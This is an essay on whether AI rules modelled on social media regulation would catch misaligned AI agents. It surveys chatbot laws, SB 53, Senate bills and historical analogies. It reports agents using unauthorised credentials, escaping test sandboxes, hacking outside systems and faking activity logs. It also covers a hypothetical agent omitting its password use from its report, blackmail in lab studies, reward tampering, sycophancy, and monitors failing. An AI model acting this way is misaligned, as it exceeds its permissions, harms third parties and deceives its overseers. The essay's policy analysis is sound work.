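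China offers a rough comparison. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user mentions suicide. The Chinese government had controlled social media tightly for years, so regret over light-touch regulation can hardly explain the draft. Chinese officials may have been reacting to the American cases, but the deaths in those cases would then still be the cause.

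### The attorneys general

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have been more explicit about applying a lesson from social media. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. They wrote that social media had hurt children partly because officials had acted too slowly. They said they had learned from this, but it took a new scandal to prompt the letter.

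The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also used a method from social media cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares their complaints with those that state attorneys general settled with Meta in August. In both, the states accuse a company of making its product hard to stop using and of collecting children's data without proper consent. But in the new complaints, the states also mention AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about such an incident. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

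This is some evidence against the idea that people who start from the social media comparison will overlook agentic misalignment. Once there was an incident to cite, the lawyers added it to the complaint. The main accusation, that a company called its product safe when it was not, applies to either kind of harm. A developer that never claimed its product was safe would be harder to sue this way.

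### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband money.

The order protects child-safety laws less than people often say. The exemption in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) only bars the legislative proposal that two White House advisers were to write for Congress from overriding state child-safety laws. The section on the task force has no such exemption, so federal lawyers may still challenge a chatbot law in court.

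Even so, the order gave state legislators a reason to choose chatbots over other AI topics. It signalled that the White House did not want a fight over protecting children. It also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. This threatens frontier laws more than chatbot laws, because frontier laws mostly require disclosure. The order also criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado cut back in 2026.

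The order can't have started the trend, because New York and California had already passed companion chatbot laws and senators had already introduced the GUARD Act. It could explain part of the surge in 2026. Republican-led states, which have more reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House, passed more than half of the year's chatbot laws up to July and no full frontier law. But Republican legislators might have voted that way without the order, and because the order applied to every state at once, there are no unaffected states to compare them with.

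### Senators who worry about both

Blumenthal and Hawley, the senators who express the most regret over social media, have also tried to address loss of control. On 29 September 2025, a month before the GUARD Act, they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is evidence against the idea that regret over social media made politicians overlook other dangers.

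The programme would collect data on several dangers, including "loss-of-control scenarios", which the bill defines to include an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". This is very close to agentic misalignment. The bill separately lists "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The bill never mentions social media. FedScoop reported that Hawley's stated reasons were national security, civil liberties and jobs.

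Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part could release its model even if the tests went badly. The bill is therefore weaker than the description in Reason (2025), which said it required the department's approval before release.

Others fit the same description. Senator Maria Cantwell said that Congress had failed to act on social media and must not make the same mistake with AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*). In October 2026 she published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Ted Cruz sponsors the CHATBOT Act and has also been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk.

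However, sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and senators may push some of their bills much harder than others. In March 2026, on the day a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, Hawley said the first thing Congress needed to do was stop chatbots from targeting children. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) quotes him as adding that if senators couldn't agree on that, he didn't know what they could agree on. He put chatbots first because a bill about children was the easiest to pass. Setting priorities this way can produce the same imbalance as a mistaken analogy, but correcting the analogy would not remove it.

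The two bills also went to different committees. The GUARD Act went to Judiciary, where both authors sit, and passed unanimously, while the evaluation bill went to Commerce, which Cruz chairs. These senators are also among the most active on technology, so their views are weak evidence about the dozens of colleagues who vote on AI bills without writing one.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

By September 2026 senators were negotiating over a much stronger federal law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce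 their own laws on some of these risks.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Nobody had yet explained what would count as reasonable. Cruz described the targets as biological and nuclear threats, so it was also unclear whether the duty would cover agents that act without authorisation.

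The talks soon stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations, said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Trump had already suggested that existing law was sufficient, so he might have vetoed a bill anyway.

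Senator Bernie Sanders went further on 23 September with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Nothing in online-safety law resembles this. Even Australia's age limit, which keeps some people off social media, doesn't forbid anyone to build it.

News about AI prompted these proposals. Rozen's reports mention agents that ignored instructions and hacked outside systems, and researchers who resigned from leading companies and gave public warnings. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said on leaving Anthropic that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Regret over social media may have made senators more willing to listen, but it does not explain why they began to discuss catastrophic risk in September.

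### Did a legal form move to a new target?

The duty of care is the best candidate for a legal idea that senators took from online safety and applied to a different target. The Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate in 2024 but not the House, would give social media platforms a duty of care toward minors. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley co-sponsored in September 2025, would apply a duty of care to AI products in general. A year later, senators were discussing a duty to prevent catastrophes. Someone could easily read this as a single idea moving from teenagers' social media to the most powerful AI models.

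The duty of care has other possible sources, though. Courts have used duties of care in negligence cases of many kinds for well over a century. A closer precedent is SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. The negotiators had not published a draft, so nobody could compare its wording with that of either bill.

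If the senators did borrow the form from online safety, that was probably sensible. A duty of care can apply to different harms, so lawmakers can replace eating disorders with engineered viruses and keep the rest. An age check is useful only when the danger depends on who the user is. Copying a clause therefore does not necessarily produce a badly aimed rule, but the risk is greater when the clause was designed around a particular harm.

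### Other histories, other lessons

Opponents of new AI rules often draw lessons from the internet of the 1990s rather than from social media. Cruz argued in 2024 that President Clinton's hands-off policy had let the American internet industry flourish and that the government should treat AI the same way. He gave light-touch regulation a lot of credit, but American companies also had a huge home market, plentiful venture capital and leading universities, and the EU gave websites fairly similar protection from liability without producing a company like Google.

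The same decade can also serve as a warning. TechRadar's opinion column *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* likens the White House's approach to AI to the early neglect of the internet and predicts that this approach will not be enough. Cruz has since supported rules for chatbots and negotiated over catastrophic risk, so his favourite comparison has not determined his position on either.

People also use nuclear technology to argue both for and against regulation. Senator Elissa Slotkin cites it as proof that the United States can put limits on a dangerous new technology, and wants a congressional committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). That committee is an awkward model because critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it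 in 1977. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that the precautionary principle had stopped the spread of nuclear power, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

Researchers mostly use the nuclear comparison to argue for control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Those on safety regulation take nuclear and aviation regulators as models, and some propose requiring developers to prove that risks are below a set level before they proceed. Hatz's summary of their lessons does not include the complaint that safety rules made reactors too expensive.

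The review also collects objections to the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose. Software is easy to copy and harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Experts also still disagree about the dangers of AI, but the power of the atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima. Several of the works respond by proposing controls on advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

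Some lessons hold despite these objections. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One work in the review concludes that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason. That lesson is about how rivals behave, so it applies even though AI is software. However, Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Work by researchers who found the comparison useless was unlikely to be among the 43, so the review can't show how often the comparison helps.

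### Timing and target

Congress has not moved much faster on chatbots than it did on social media once the harm was visible, although regret is supposed to make lawmakers act sooner. A Facebook employee leaked the company's research on teenagers in September 2021. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act five months later, and a committee approved it five months after that. The GUARD Act, which covers chatbots, was introduced two months after the Raine lawsuit and a year after Garcia's, and a committee approved it six months later. Neither bill has become law.

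The difference was how early the harm became visible. The leak came 17 years after Facebook's launch, whereas Garcia sued less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Much of that difference is due to the technology and to the lawyers who were ready for it. The deaths explain more of the speed than the comparison does, but the comparison probably explains some of it, particularly in the states, where legislators had recently written age limits for social media and could adapt them.

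The comparison with social media explains legislators' choice of remedies better than their choice of harms. Age checks, parental controls and limits on addictive features were all in social media bills before anyone applied them to chatbots. But legislators aimed these measures at suicide and sexual conversations because of specific cases involving chatbots. In Europe, where regret over social media is also strong, lawmakers based the AI Act on product safety law.

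The evidence is weak for the more serious charge, that chatbot bills crowded out rules for frontier models. The best evidence is that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act in the same year that its chairman failed to produce a bill on catastrophic risk. But the negotiators disagreed about the catastrophic-risk bill itself, and would have done so even if the Senate had had no interest in chatbots. That bill would have gone much further than the CHATBOT Act, including by letting the federal government block a company's product and by ending some state laws.

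## Would rules modelled on social media catch an AI agent that acts against its instructions?

Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to fix a software fault that charges some customers twice. The shop gives the agent the program's code and made-up orders for testing. The agent can't reproduce the fault with those orders, so it uses a password it found in an old file to enter the real customer database. It copies several thousand orders, finds and repairs the fault, and reports that the job is done without mentioning the password.

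The manager is pleased that the double charges have stopped. But the shop never gave the agent that password, and nobody knows that customers' names and addresses are now in a test folder. An agent that does this to fix a small fault might do something similar in a hospital or a bank.

### What the rules from social media would detect

Six kinds of rule are common in social media laws or in proposals for them. None would detect the login.

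| Rule | Why it would miss the login |
|---|---|
| Age checks | The user is an adult employee of the shop. |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | The shop already knows, since it chose to use an AI agent. |
| Content filters | The agent wrote ordinary code and a polite report, with nothing obscene or violent to block. |
| Notice and removal | The agent published nothing, and nobody knows that there are copies to delete. |
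| User complaints | The manager got the repair and has nothing to complain about. |
| Reports on recommendation systems | The agent doesn't choose which posts people see. |

Complaints and removal requests depend on somebody noticing the harm. A parent can read a chatbot's messages to a child, and a woman can recognise herself in a fake image. But a shop's customers don't use its AI agent and can't see what it did. Harm also went unnoticed in the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which its models entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during tests that year. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed.

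Content filters are more promising, because developers can adapt the technique. A filter is usually a program that reads text and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A similar program could check each action an agent is about to take and block any that uses a password not on an approved list. Developers already use monitors like this. But a law that requires filters for sexual material gives them no reason to build one for passwords, so lawmakers would have to specify what the new filter should block.

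### What frontier laws would detect

Legislators wrote frontier AI laws partly to address loss of control, but those laws probably wouldn't catch the login either. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks, and one misused password falls far below that level. The framework would help only if the developer had promised in it to monitor its agents' actions, because the law holds developers to their own promises.

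Such promises can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and called some language in its framework ambiguous. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

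The duty to report incidents would not require the developer to report anything about the shop. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the final law counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although a California Senate press release for the bill had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that developers would have to report.

This gap also exempted a much larger incident from reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI had told the models to hack targets inside the test, but they went outside it to look for the answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models used stolen credentials and other methods, and took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According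 to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

That conclusion is open to doubt, because faked logs look a lot like the deception that developers must report even when nobody is hurt. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion for deception covers only tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. Still, the law requires a report only if the deception also shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably decide that the faked logs did not. The shop's agent only left the password out of its report, which is much weaker evidence.

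Industry lobbying explains the high threshold better than regret over social media does. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but he wrote both bills and so is not a neutral judge.

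The threshold also conflicts with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 should produce evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Such a law should collect reports of near misses, like the stuck valve in Ohio that preceded the Three Mile Island accident. If developers report only after a death or an injury, the state will miss most of the useful warnings.

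An audit could find the shop's login only if the auditor looked in the right place. SB 53 doesn't require audits, and the ones in Illinois start in 2028. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 test runs it first reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The auditor would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

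Auditors therefore need software that can scan every record, but that software can also fail. Anthropic later acknowledged that its scan had missed a set of records that included a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Auditors also need permission to investigate. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

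An engineer at the developer might instead notice the login in the agent's records and want to warn the state. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), so an ordinary engineer might not qualify. Late amendments had narrowed the group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The warning must also concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself, and a misused password at an online shop is probably neither.

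### Harm inside the developer's own systems

Now suppose a developer's own engineers ask an unreleased model to fix a fault in the software that trains the next one, and the model uses an administrator's password that nobody gave it. There is no customer to complain, and social media rules would not apply because they cover services that companies offer to the public. SB 53 does cover internal use, but the risk summaries that large developers send the state need not mention an individual login like this one.

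Some specialists think the greater danger now comes from models used inside the companies that develop them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic likewise considers catastrophic harm from external use of its models unlikely compared with internal use, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). An agent inside a developer may be able to reach the training code or the monitoring system. Developers also remove safeguards for some tests of what a model can do, so the model being tested may have fewer restrictions than the one customers use.

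METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for rules that cover all of development, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, in August 2026, OpenAI took a similar position and asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

The request may also serve OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that makes AI control systems, warned in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. He accepted that the requested change could help OpenAI and still be necessary. His objection is fairly weak while most of SB 53's duties fall only on developers with large revenues. It would be stronger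 if California extended the monitoring duty to everyone who trains a frontier model.

### How much evidence is there of misaligned agents?

Until recently, most of the evidence that AI agents act against their instructions came from invented situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them a reason to act against it, such as a plan to replace them. Some models chose blackmail in most trials, and direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the situations to leave few good options, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

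The incidents of 2026 involved real victims. Anthropic at first called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left internet access open, although the models had been told in their prompts that they had none. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also misread evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the worst episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

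Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had goals beyond the assigned task. The shop's agent has no secret plan either, so a law that covers only AI systems with their own aims would not apply to it. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. In September, the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

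Newer models seem to behave better. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did better in controlled tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Using outside credentials or files is very close to what the shop's agent did.

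The 3.1% figure is hard to apply to real work because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Such suspicion could raise or lower the figure. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the trials where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. But in the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and went ahead with harmful actions.

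A new model won't necessarily be better than the last one either. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but the public depends on the company being willing to act on them.

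The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) how agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. In December, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

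A law that required monitoring would also need to require tests of whether the monitors work. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

### The case for dealing with chatbots first

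The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have already linked harm from chatbots to particular people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but even slightly worse responses could matter a great deal at that scale. No known death has resulted from an agent exceeding its instructions. In the most serious of the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

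The victims also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A company can limit what its agents may access, hire security staff and sue a developer that causes damage, but a lonely 14-year-old can do none of these things. Developers will lose business customers if they don't stop their agents from misusing passwords, whereas a company that sells companionship may earn more when a user becomes attached. So there is a good case for stricter rules on companion chatbots than on coding agents, at least for the harms seen so far.

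This argument is weakest for rare, very large harms. Business customers can't punish a developer for an incident inside its own systems if they never hear about it, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands. Past harm is also a poor guide to future harm when agents' abilities are changing so quickly.

Lawmakers can learn more from social media than how to filter content. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) recommends independent audits, access for outside researchers and legal protection for those who study AI systems. Social media companies often restricted researchers' access to data, and Appel wants AI companies to avoid repeating this mistake. These measures would also help with the shop's agent, because an outside researcher with access to records of agents' actions could look for misused passwords.

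Appel's comparison works less well for agents in general. It covers 21 features of generative AI and social media, such as whether they personalise what users see and whether their workings are hidden. The two match on 12, and Appel concludes that, for regulation, most of the other differences are of degree rather than kind. That is plausible for content moderation, the paper's subject. But the 21 features don't include the ability to act outside a conversation, which is how the shop's agent did its damage. Appel was writing mainly about the chatbots of 2024, so this omission limits how far the argument extends but doesn't make it wrong.

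### Do flattering chatbots and disobedient agents share a cause?

A chatbot that flatters a troubled teenager and an agent that misuses a password may be going wrong for the same reason. Developers train both to score well on some measure, such as users' approval or the number of tests passed. The measure only partly matches what people want, and the system learns to raise the score in ways nobody intended.

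Suppose a user's rating of an answer is the sum of how much it helps and how much it flatters, and that the two vary independently, follow bell curves and have the same variance. If a developer picks answers with higher ratings, on average half of the improvement in the rating is real help and half is flattery. If flattery has twice the variance of helpfulness, only a third is real help. For a coding agent, the equivalent of flattery is anything that makes a test pass without doing the job properly.

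There is good evidence that this happens with flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. It also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so training on people's preferences can reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it was too flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it concluded had probably contributed to the problem.

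AI companies have a reason to tolerate some flattery from their models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Social media companies had a similar incentive when they designed feeds to hold people's attention.

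Agents also cheat to raise their scores. The models that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test. UK AISI describes a test that a set-up mistake made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

It is less certain whether one kind of cheating leads to the other. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, beginning with ones that rewarded flattery. They gave it a chance to change the program that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did in 100,000. Further training against flattery made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it. The effect was very small, and the researchers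 had designed the tasks to encourage cheating.

Anthropic looked for such a cause in its own training and found no clear one. The biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. This is some evidence against a simple version of the shared-cause argument, though a habit could also come from an earlier stage of training.

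If the argument is even partly right, lawmakers could help with both problems by requiring developers to state what they train their systems to maximise, and to test for ways a system can raise its score without doing what people want. Many chatbot laws make a start by forbidding rewards designed to keep children talking, but they apply only to children and companion chatbots, and they address only engagement. Nobody trained the shop's agent to keep the manager chatting, so a rule about engagement wouldn't cover it, even if the underlying cause were the same.

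### Does attention to one risk crowd out the other?

Critics of chatbot bills worry that lawmakers will neglect dangerous agents. Appel made the opposite complaint in 2024, that some AI companies were more concerned with extreme risks in the distant future than with current ones such as bias.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

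The experiments are good evidence that people can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another, but they are much weaker evidence about legislatures. A person answering a survey can give two risks the highest score, while a committee with time for one more bill has to choose. Participants also read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas politicians hear about some risks for years. And the experiments mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, while the worry about chatbot bills is that present harms distract legislators from catastrophic risks.

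State lawmaking gives little support to crowding out. California and New York, the only states to pass frontier AI laws in 2025, both passed companion chatbot laws that year. In September 2026, according to Nair (2026), bills on independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats were all awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, also wrote a 2025 bill to restrict companion chatbots for children.

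But these are large states with full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, which can pass more laws of every kind. Crowding out should be easiest to find in states with the least legislative time, such as Texas, where the legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. A fair test would compare states with similar sessions and similar interest in AI to see whether those that spent more time on chatbots then did less about agents. Only three states have passed full frontier laws, so there is not yet enough variation to give a clear answer.

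## How can lawmakers learn from an earlier technology without copying its errors?

Pressure to act is usually greatest just after a crisis, when people know least about what caused it. Bennear advises governments to "deflect and reflect" while they can't yet tell whether they had bad luck or face a new level of risk. Deflecting means reducing the pressure with measures that are purely political or that the government would have taken anyway. Reflecting means starting to collect data to help officials understand the risk before the next event. If California legislators followed this advice after their hearing on the Hugging Face attack, they might require developers to keep full records of what their agents do, and put off deciding on licences or bans until somebody had studied those records.

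Deflecting with a purely political measure works by persuading people that the government has dealt with the problem, so they may have lost interest by the time the data arrive. Legislators who expect this have a reason to pass an imperfect law while they can.

Delay can also let a bad practice become normal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the history of the polygraph, or lie detector, which a Californian police officer first tried on a real crime in 1921. Judges mostly refused to accept its results, but employers liked it, and by 1983 Americans were taking more than a million tests a year for jobs outside the federal government. Lawmakers can still act after a technology is established, but Congress didn't ban most private employers from using the polygraph until 1988, 67 years after that first case.

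### Deciding only what can't wait

A government can sometimes act on the urgent part of a problem and leave the rest until it knows more. American officials missed a chance to do this in 1976, after a new flu strain similar to the 1918 pandemic strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that officials were thinking of two more recent pandemics. In 1957 they had given people only about a quarter of the vaccine before the flu spread widely, and in 1968 they had noticed the new strain too late. This time they wanted to vaccinate everyone before the next winter, and Congress provided $135 million.

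The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the government suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse or kill. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million other people.

In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study for the US health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for "deciding more than had to be decided". The country had to start making vaccine at once, but it didn't have to commit in March to injecting everyone. Most of the government's experts had put the chance of an epidemic at 2% to 20%, according to ProPublica's *Our Goal Should Be to Crush the Curve*, a 2020 interview with Fineberg. Senior officials never asked for these figures, and a memo that reached President Ford called a widespread epidemic a "strong possibility".

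The experts' figures would have supported making the vaccine. The 1957 pandemic cost the United States about $7 billion. If a new pandemic would have cost as much and the vaccine could have prevented all the damage, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above 1.9%. Injecting people was a separate decision, because nobody can take back an injection. The chance of an epidemic also fell over the summer as no new cases appeared anywhere. One government adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic.

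The objection to storing the vaccine was that distributing it might again take too long. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, but *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) points out that this policy relied on an uneven system for detecting outbreaks. Fineberg accepts that if the flu had spread, the book about 1976 would have been about the failure to vaccinate enough people.

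Even so, officials could have announced in March what evidence would make them start or cancel the injections. Once they had promised to immunise the whole population, they found it very hard to change course, according to Fielding's *Managing Public Health Risks*. Legislators could do the same for AI agents by giving a regulator the power to halt a release and stating in advance which test results or incidents would justify a halt.

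### Comparing the two technologies

Neustadt also wrote *Thinking in Time* with the historian Ernest May to help officials avoid being misled by history. *Book Review of Thinking Time* (Garzon, 2023) describes their method, in which officials first list what is known, unclear and presumed about their situation, then list its similarities to and differences from any past case that comes to mind. Neustadt and May admired how President Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The advisers brought up Pearl Harbor and the Suez crisis but soon decided that neither was a good guide.

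Some AI agents are known to have broken into outside systems without permission, but it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary work. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on what many people assume, that a business would notice if its own agent did this.

Neustadt and May hoped only for marginal improvements. One reviewer, Margaret Jane Wyszomirski, objected that they did not compare their own cases systematically. A more practical problem is that any two technologies have countless similarities and differences, so people can choose the ones that support what they already wanted. It helps to list only the features that affect whether the old rules would work, as in this table.

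| Question | Social media | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | Often other users, with help from feeds that the company designed | The system itself, while doing a task that somebody gave it |
| Who sees it? | Often the victim, a parent or another user | Often nobody, unless someone checks the agent's records |
| How fast does it spread? | A post can reach millions of people in hours, while harm to mental health builds up over years | Agents can take thousands of actions in hours, and copies of a model share its faults |
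| Can anyone undo it? | Platforms can delete posts but rarely every copy, and some victims have died | Companies can change passwords and restore files, but they can't recall stolen data |

The differences affect the choice of rule. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a sexual image after the victim reports it. An agent can finish an attack in an afternoon, so a rule for agents has to rely on automatic monitoring and on limits to what the agents can access. The last row shows less of a contrast because both kinds of product can cause permanent harm, which is a reason to test both before release.

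In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) uses a similar method to compare generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He considers how dangerous each technology is, whether it has both military and civilian uses, how hard it is to develop, and whether it depends on physical things that governments can control.

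Vermeer thinks parts of the system for regulating nuclear technology could suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment inspectors can track. If the risks are minimal, the looser approach taken to the internet might be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, genetic engineering is a better model. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to pause some experiments while they worked out safety rules. This succeeded partly because they were a small group who agreed on the danger. Encryption is mostly a warning, because American export controls failed to stop the software from spreading.

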